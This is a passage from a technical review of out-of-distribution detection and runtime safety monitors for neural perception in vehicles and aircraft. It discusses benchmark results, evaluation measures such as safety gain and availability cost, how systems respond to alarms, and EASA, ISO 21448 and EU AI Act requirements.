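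The thresholds explain part of the poor results. For the reconstruction monitor, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the average error on the training pictures of each class. If errors are spread evenly around their average, half of all familiar pictures exceed it, and the false alarm rates in the three novel-class tests were 50%, 56% and 63%. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence on any training picture, which should flag almost no familiar pictures, yet it flagged 99% of the German signs. At a temperature of 1,000, all 43 outputs are close to 1/43, or 0.0233, and the threshold was 0.0237. These values are so close that a small difference in how the software processed the two sets of pictures could have caused the false alarms.

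The snow result is doubtful too. The snow and fog tests both used unaltered German signs as the familiar pictures, so the same monitor should have had about the same false alarm rate in each. Instead, the rate was 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test. The researchers tried two training procedures for this monitor, so the two results may come from different versions of it. If the detection rate in snow had stayed the same but the false alarm rate had been 50%, as in the Belgian test, the correlation would have been about 0.17 instead of 0.81.

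Ferreira and colleagues tuned the monitors without OOD examples because a carmaker wouldn't have examples of every surprise. But they could have used held-out familiar pictures to set each threshold at a chosen false alarm rate, such as 5%. They also didn't report AUROC, so we can't tell how much better thresholds would have improved the results. The benchmark is good evidence that these three monitors failed as configured on a small network, but weaker evidence about monitors in general.

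The monitors also took about 96% of the total processing time, and the reconstruction monitor needed 99 MB of memory to check a classifier of about 4 MB.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

A better threshold can't help if the score ranks inputs badly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem has no simple fix. Low confidence indicates uncertainty about which known label applies, and a large feature distance means the input produces unusual features. Neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. Training a network to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog.

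Detectors that rely on a network's features can miss unfamiliar inputs whose features resemble those of the training data. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test pictures correctly, but the features it produced for pictures of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

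Networks were sometimes unsure about familiar pictures and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar pictures. With these photographs as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting novel classes was only about 0.6. Networks were as confident about striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet pictures, although "striped" isn't an ImageNet class. Across 14 networks, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures as familiar on average.

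The language experiment is less convincing. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from OOD features, both taken from the last hidden layer, to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. No real detector could be trained this way in advance, because the training requires examples of the OOD inputs. Even this classifier made errors on difficult sets, and for the largest network, a DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. A more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might separate the inputs better, so the researchers' description of this error as irreducible is too strong.

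The detectors also made errors because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the OOD pictures to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of OOD pictures made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose the right directions without knowing what kinds of OOD inputs the network will receive.

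Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a set of unrelated pictures helped it detect most kinds of novel class, but lowered its accuracy on changed pictures of known classes by more than 10%.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for objects similar to the examples in that class. A network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
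- Bayesian methods measure how uncertain the network's weights are. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so detection can get worse with more training data.
- Combining confidence with feature distance helped on some datasets but not consistently.

Detectors that model the familiar inputs directly and flag any input with a low probability density, p(x), can fail even when the model is exact. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which familiar inputs are numbers spread normally around 0 and OOD inputs are spread normally around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density falls equally on both sides of 0, so −3 and 3 get the same score, although 3 is far more likely to be an OOD input. This score has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 reaches 0.92 because it assigns lower densities to larger numbers. The ideal score is the ratio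 p(x|OOD)/p(x), which depends on the unfamiliar inputs as well as the familiar ones.

An engineer who has only familiar data can't compute that ratio, so every detector has to assume something about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and it isn't reasonable to fault a detector just for doing so. Confidence and feature distance can still be useful where their assumptions hold, as they often do for inputs very different from the training data. The experiments strongly suggest that no single score will work for every kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining, which generally improves detection but doesn't remove the problem.

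### Near and far novel classes

Recent results depend heavily on how similar the novel classes are to the known ones. Hu and colleagues used a CLIP model whose class representations change as pictures arrive. The method starts from the text representation of each known class and each negative label. When the NegLabel score is at least 0.95, it adjusts the representations of the known classes to fit the picture, and when the score is 0.05 or less, it adjusts those of the negative labels. It ignores pictures in between. Its results were:

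| Known classes | Near novel classes accepted | AUROC, near | Far novel classes accepted | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 0.957 | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 0.894 | 22.0% | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 0.858 | 13.2% | 0.977 |

On ImageNet, the new method still accepted about half of the near classes, a clear improvement on plain NegLabel (69.5%) and MCM (79.0%). CLIP may also have learned about many of these "novel" objects from the web.

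Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to a mismatch between text and picture representations. They prove that the best class representations are combinations of picture features, and that a text representation differs from the best one by at least the part of the text representation that lies outside the space those features span. But with more pictures than dimensions, the features may span the whole space, which reduces this guaranteed difference to zero. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

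Scores for a whole picture can also miss a difference in one part. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the parts of each class, such as a bird's head and wings. Their detector finds each part, blurs the rest of the picture and checks whether the part fits its description. It also compares the arrangement of the parts with their arrangement in a small set of training pictures. In a test with known and novel kinds of bird, MCM accepted 73.0% of the novel birds as known, while the new detector accepted 22.7%.

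Checking how an object's parts are arranged helps a detector flag objects with familiar parts in the wrong places. On computer-generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, the part-based detector had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.545 for MCM. However, the part-based detector still accepted 46.4% of those pictures. It also processed only 1.5 pictures a second, which is too slow for a moving car, while MCM processed 89.

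### Mislabelled and contaminated test sets

Some pictures that count as familiar in these tests are really OOD. An earlier project had been unable to assign 2,597 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to any ImageNet class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues re-examined these in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). Two annotators judged each picture with help from a language model's description and reverse image search, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 655 showed an identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes, 962 contained a known class, and 980 were too unclear to decide.

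An ordinary test counts it as a false alarm when a detector correctly flags one of the 655 pictures. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector is allowed to flag 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures, and these 655 could make up 26% of those flags.

Several sets of supposedly OOD pictures contain objects from ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts those pictures appears to have made a mistake. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, and reported the best result on each set. The acceptance rates on 11 uncleaned sets ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% and averaged 22.6%. On the combined cleaned parts of the same sets, the rate was 12.2%. The cleaned collection weights the sets differently, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

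The 655 pictures also form a new and very hard test. The best detector using EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier set that its creators had checked for contamination. More than half of the 655 show something closely related to a known class, such as a different breed or a similar instrument. The people who built ImageNet had also mistaken all 655 for known classes, so the 65% is probably much higher than the rate for a typical novel object.

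The choice of negative labels made a large difference for vision-language models. Across eight models, NegLabel with general dictionary words accepted an average of 74.6% of the 655 pictures. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead used 20 close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model, the average fell to 58.6%. With the correct names of the 655 objects as negative labels, the average was 13.8%, and the best model accepted 6.0%. This fits the experiment in which Li and colleagues selected the useful features. The models' features contain most of the information needed to separate the pictures, but using it requires knowing roughly what to look for.

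### Bad weather and novel classes together

Most tests compare clean images of familiar objects with clean images of novel ones. But when a car meets an unfamiliar vehicle in fog, the fog also obscures the familiar objects around it. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at full strength to both kinds of image. A detector had to accept the known objects and flag the novel ones despite the corruption.

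Their own detector, DART, doesn't use the training data. It learns from the incoming pictures, in batches:

1. In the first batch, it splits the pictures into a high-confidence group and a low-confidence group, and averages the features of each. These averages are its *prototypes* for known and novel objects.
2. In each later batch, it measures every picture's distance from both prototypes. The familiarity score is 1 − d_known/(d_known + d_novel), so a picture at distance 3 from the known prototype and 6 from the novel one scores 0.67.
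3. It splits the batch again using these scores, leaves out extreme pictures and moves each prototype towards its group's new average.
4. Every few batches, it checks whether the prototypes have changed places, and swaps them back if they have.

DART averages the scores from several layers, because different corruptions damage different layers. With ImageNet as the known data, the average AUROCs over five sets of novel pictures were:

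| Detector | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| ODIN | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| DART | 0.961 | 0.891 |

DART accepted 19.2% of the corrupted novel pictures, compared with 59.3% for ODIN, the next best. Lee and colleagues think methods based on training statistics fail because those statistics no longer match the incoming pictures. That mismatch could explain a fall to 0.5, but 0.263 means that corrupted known objects usually got higher novelty scores than corrupted novel ones, so something else must also be affecting the scores.

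DART avoids part of the problem that Li and colleagues describe, because it uses unlabelled OOD inputs to find the direction in feature space that separates them from familiar ones. But this requires the OOD inputs to be reasonably common and similar to each other. In the main tests, half of every batch was OOD, usually from a single dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five OOD datasets, DART's AUROC fell to 0.681. On corrupted images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen to fool a classifier, its AUROC was 0.666, about the same as the best older method.

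Tracking reportedly still works when only 1% of inputs are novel, if the prototypes are stable from the start. Rarer novel inputs could be harder to handle. If one input in 1,000 is novel, about 82% of batches of 200 contain none, but the method still splits each batch in two. It could then move the "novel" prototype towards unusual pictures of known objects.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

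As with the medical test used for screening, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them, has a false alarm rate of 5%, and receives 100,000 inputs, of which one in 1,000 is OOD:

| | OOD | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are right. If half the inputs were OOD, as in the main DART tests, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. If the scores for OOD and in-distribution inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99.

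Detectors do worse than this on novel classes that resemble the training classes. Hu and colleagues' method catches about 47% of such inputs in the ImageNet test at a 5% false alarm rate, so if one input in 1,000 were OOD, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 90 false alarms a minute. For half of the 95% detector's alarms to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the usual setting.

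Requiring an alarm in three consecutive pictures could help, depending on how independent the detector's errors are from one picture to the next. If they were fully independent, the detection rate would fall to 86% and the false alarm rate to 0.0125%, and 87% of alarms would be correct. But consecutive pictures from a car show nearly the same scene, so a harmless object that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger the next two. If the detector always gave the same result for each object in all three pictures, the share of correct alarms would stay at 2%.

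## From spotting an unfamiliar input to preventing a wrong decision

An alarm about an unfamiliar input is useful only if it prevents a wrong decision. Networks classify many unfamiliar inputs correctly and some familiar ones wrongly, so even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would raise needless alarms and miss errors.

### The operational design domain and the model scope

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also defines it for a single machine-learning component, with limits on things like place, weather and time of day.

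A network's model scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly. Engineers choose the operational design domain (ODD), but the model scope depends on what the network learned, so retraining changes it. Listing the whole scope would require the correct label of every possible input, so engineers can only estimate it from labelled examples.

Suppose a car is meant to drive at night, but its network was trained only on daytime images. A 30 speed-limit sign seen at night is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. If the network still reads the sign correctly, the sign is also inside the model scope.

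| | Network is right (inside its scope) | Network is wrong (outside its scope) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary 30 sign read as "30" | An ordinary 30 sign read as "80" |
| Unfamiliar input | A 30 sign in heavy snow read as "30" | A 40 sign, absent from the label list, read as "60" |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should reject the bottom row. A monitor meant to prevent errors should reject the right-hand column.

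Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be very different from detecting errors. In the brightness test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when brightness was doubled. Suppose a detector receives the 10,000 original pictures and their brightened copies, and rejects all the copies and none of the originals. It catches 1,960 of the 2,590 errors, or 76%, but it also rejects 8,040 correct answers, so only about one rejection in five catches an error.

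Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, also argue that a monitor should not flag unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right. They set their thresholds so that 90% of correctly classified familiar pictures raised no alarm. But their tests excluded unfamiliar pictures that the network classified correctly, so needless alarms on those pictures didn't count against their monitors.

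### A perfect detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They knew which dataset each picture came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejected every picture from the OOD set and accepted every picture from the ordinary test set.

They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house numbers as familiar data. They paired each with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, of which three had novel classes, three had changes in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three had adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each of the 27 OOD sets, which gave 54 tests.

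For novel classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. The errors it missed were all on familiar pictures. It was always right to reject a novel picture, because the network had no correct label for it. For changed pictures and attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Even 0.93 is probably optimistic for real use, because novel pictures were common in these tests. In the earlier example with 50 novel inputs in 1,000 and 96% accuracy on the rest, a perfect novelty detector would catch 50 of the 88 errors, or 57%. If only one input in 1,000 were novel, it would catch about 2% of the errors. Errors on novel objects might be more dangerous, but the detector would miss every error on familiar ones.

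Testing monitors on OOD detection can also lead engineers to choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to detect unfamiliar pictures or errors. The box monitor was clearly the best at catching errors, but it didn't stand out at catching unfamiliar pictures.

They also found that leaving out misclassified training pictures when building a simple box monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 0.68. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor built from all 50,000 treats the features of those 127 as normal.

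### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor does for a system. For a classifier whose errors are all equally serious, they are:

- *Safety gain*: the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- *Residual hazard*: the share of all inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
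- *Availability cost*: the share of all inputs that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. In the earlier example of a confidence threshold, out of 1,000 answers, the system rejected 48 wrong ones (a safety gain of 0.048), accepted 40 wrong ones (a residual hazard of 0.040) and rejected 32 right ones (an availability cost of 0.032).

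A monitor can reduce the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every input, so the measure is of little use without the availability cost. A useful baseline is a monitor that rejects the same number of inputs at random. The confidence threshold rejected 8% of inputs. Random rejection at that rate would have left a residual hazard of 0.92 × 0.088, or 0.081, about twice what the threshold left.

The general definitions replace right and wrong with scores for safety and for progress on the system's task. Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it. Residual hazard is the safety that a perfect network would provide minus the safety of the monitored system. Availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor. Engineers can use the scores to give serious errors more weight. For example, misreading a stop sign as "30" puts a car in more danger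 than misreading a 30 sign as "20".

### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario and colleagues used these measures in a 2026 experiment on landing aircraft by camera. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, to draw a box around the runway in computer-generated pictures. The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft position and attitude within set limits. Only 64% of the 12,212 training pictures met the limits on position and attitude, so the researchers removed the rest.

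The test set had 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. An answer counted as wrong if the model missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered.

Three monitors checked each picture in turn:

1. The position monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits in the ODD. It didn't examine the picture.
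2. The input monitor measured the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected it if any of these was extreme compared with the training pictures.
3. The feature monitor was a box monitor on the values near the model's output. Dario and colleagues built it only from correct detections.

The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected pictures that were errors |
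|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Position and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Position and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Input and feature | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Without a monitor, the model made errors on 20.2% of the pictures. All three monitors together cut the accepted errors to 10.5% of all pictures, but they also rejected correct predictions on 31.1% of all pictures.

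The three monitors did only a little better than random rejection. They rejected 40.8% of the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have left a residual hazard of 0.120 instead of 0.105. Among the accepted pictures, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Only the feature monitor's rejections contained clearly more errors than a random sample would.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 0.097 was close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence that the monitors catch different kinds of error, because three monitors that rejected pictures independently and at random, at the same rates, would have had a combined gain of about 0.086.

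The model found 78.1% of the runways, and each picture contained exactly one, so it should have made errors on at least 21.9% of the pictures, not the reported 20.2%. This discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

### The same monitors on damaged pictures

In a second experiment, the researchers applied five kinds of corruption to the test pictures at three strengths each. The position monitor couldn't detect any of them, because they didn't change the aircraft's position. Some results for the other two monitors, as percentages of all pictures, were:

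| Corruption | Model errors | Errors caught, input monitor | Right answers rejected, input monitor | Errors caught, feature monitor | Right answers rejected, feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, weakest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
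| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every picture. This is the right response when the model is wrong four times in five. But the monitor also rejected nearly every picture under the weakest noise, when the model was still right about two thirds of the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. These rejections would matter more if a camera fault made every picture taken during a flight noisy.

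The feature monitor did worse than chance under the strongest noise, rejecting 46% of the right answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it checks the features of each box the model draws, and if noise makes the model miss the runway, there may be no box to check.

Neither monitor detected the medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the error rate. The input monitor rejected about as many pictures as it did without corruption, so the blur probably left the monitor's four measurements mostly within their normal ranges.

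The monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones might do much better. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the availability they measured is too low for safety-critical use.

### From single pictures to accidents

A monitor that does well when judged by its errors on single images can do much worse when it controls a vehicle. Guerin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the simulated car braked if its object detector found someone in its path. A monitor also stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or an object appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of damage to the images.

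| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error by the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first count, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of frames. By the second, it prevented half of the collisions, apparently four out of eight, but cut the car's driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so far because a false alarm came every 15 frames on average, and a single alarm ended a run that could have lasted up to 220 frames. The simulation exaggerates the loss, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm.

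False alarms can also make a system less safe. The same researchers studied a drone that has lost its position and must make an emergency landing. Its network looks for areas without roads or buildings, and a monitor re-examines each candidate at a higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road. The safety gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored each candidate area separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone landed. In some cases the gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good landing place.

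*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting accidents instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The monitor predicts a vehicle's path, allows a margin for error and raises an alarm if the vehicle might break a safety rule, such as staying clear of obstacles. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets the margin, widening it after wrong predictions and narrowing it after correct ones. The monitor also keeps retraining its predictor on recent data so that the margin doesn't become needlessly wide.

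In tests with a small car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones, the monitor caught most violations in time, even in unfamiliar conditions. Adaptive conformal prediction guarantees a chosen average error rate over a long run, however much the data shift, but it doesn't guarantee that rate at any particular moment. The monitor needs the obstacles' positions, so it may not help if the car's cameras fail to detect a pedestrian.

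### What to do after an alarm

Ferreira and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that most studies of monitors don't examine what happens after the alarm. A document classifier can abstain and leave the page for a person to sort, but a moving car can't, because continuing at the same speed is also a decision.

The best response depends partly on what is wrong with the input:

| Input | What may help | What is unlikely to help |
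|---|---|---|
| Object of a novel class | Avoiding the object without naming it | Any method that looks for a better label on the list |
| Adversarial sign | A speed limit stored in a map | Trusting the network because it is confident |
| Known object that looks unusual | Looking for a part that has not changed, such as the face of a pedestrian in a winter coat | A noise filter |
| Noise or fog | A filter made for that damage, or a sensor that it doesn't affect | A second camera of the same type |
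| Black frame | Another sensor or, briefly, earlier frames | A noise filter |

A self-driving car can decide when to brake for an object of a novel class by comparing its braking distance with the distance a laser measures. This doesn't require a label, but a car that stopped for every object would be nearly useless. If the network can't tell a car from a truck, the system can use the broader label "vehicle", which may be all it needs to keep a safe distance.

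A simple alarm doesn't show which row of the table applies. Separate monitors, like those in the runway experiment, provide some of this information. An alarm from the position monitor means the aircraft is outside its limits, so cleaning the picture would not help. An alarm from the input monitor suggests a problem with the weather or the camera.

The time available also limits the choice. The ODD in the runway experiment covers distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft covers 3 nautical miles in about 79 seconds, which may be enough for a pilot to check the instruments and take over, but it covers 0.08 nautical miles in about 2 seconds.

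Handing control to a person is dangerous when someone must react fast. A car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to understand the situation. In Tempe, the operator was looking down until about a second before the impact. The driver also has to notice the alarm, and people learn to ignore an alarm that is often false.

Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but not on a motorway. Suppose an emergency stop on a motorway causes a crash 1 time in 10,000, and ignoring a justified alarm causes a crash 1 time in 100. If stopping prevents the crash that ignoring the alarm would cause, it makes the car safer only when more than 1% of alarms are justified. Slowing down a little carries less risk, so it can be worthwhile even when fewer alarms are justified. A car could therefore slow down when an alarm is raised and stop only if other evidence confirms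 it.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a more general solution, in which the system switches to a simpler, safer controller that doesn't depend on the faulty component. This is hard for vision, because even a simple controller has to know where the road and the pedestrians are, and often only a neural network can provide that information. They think ways to return such systems to safety deserve much more research.

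### What standards and law require

European aviation guidance starts from the operational design domain (ODD), which EASA's framework requires engineers to define for the machine-learning component itself (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain, including tests of robustness and of unusual cases. It also expects developers to detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. On human oversight, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

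Much of this framework is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024. It published a draft of the third in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is a voluntary standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm can't handle a situation. Manufacturers that follow it must look for conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict its use, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They must also search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about and keep watching for them once the vehicle is on the road. The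 Tempe crash is the kind of case the standard addresses, because the system reported no sensor faults and the software followed its design.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires measures against adversarial inputs, where appropriate. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or require an OOD detector.

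The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

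Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. But when the European Commission adopts new rules for AI safety components under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.
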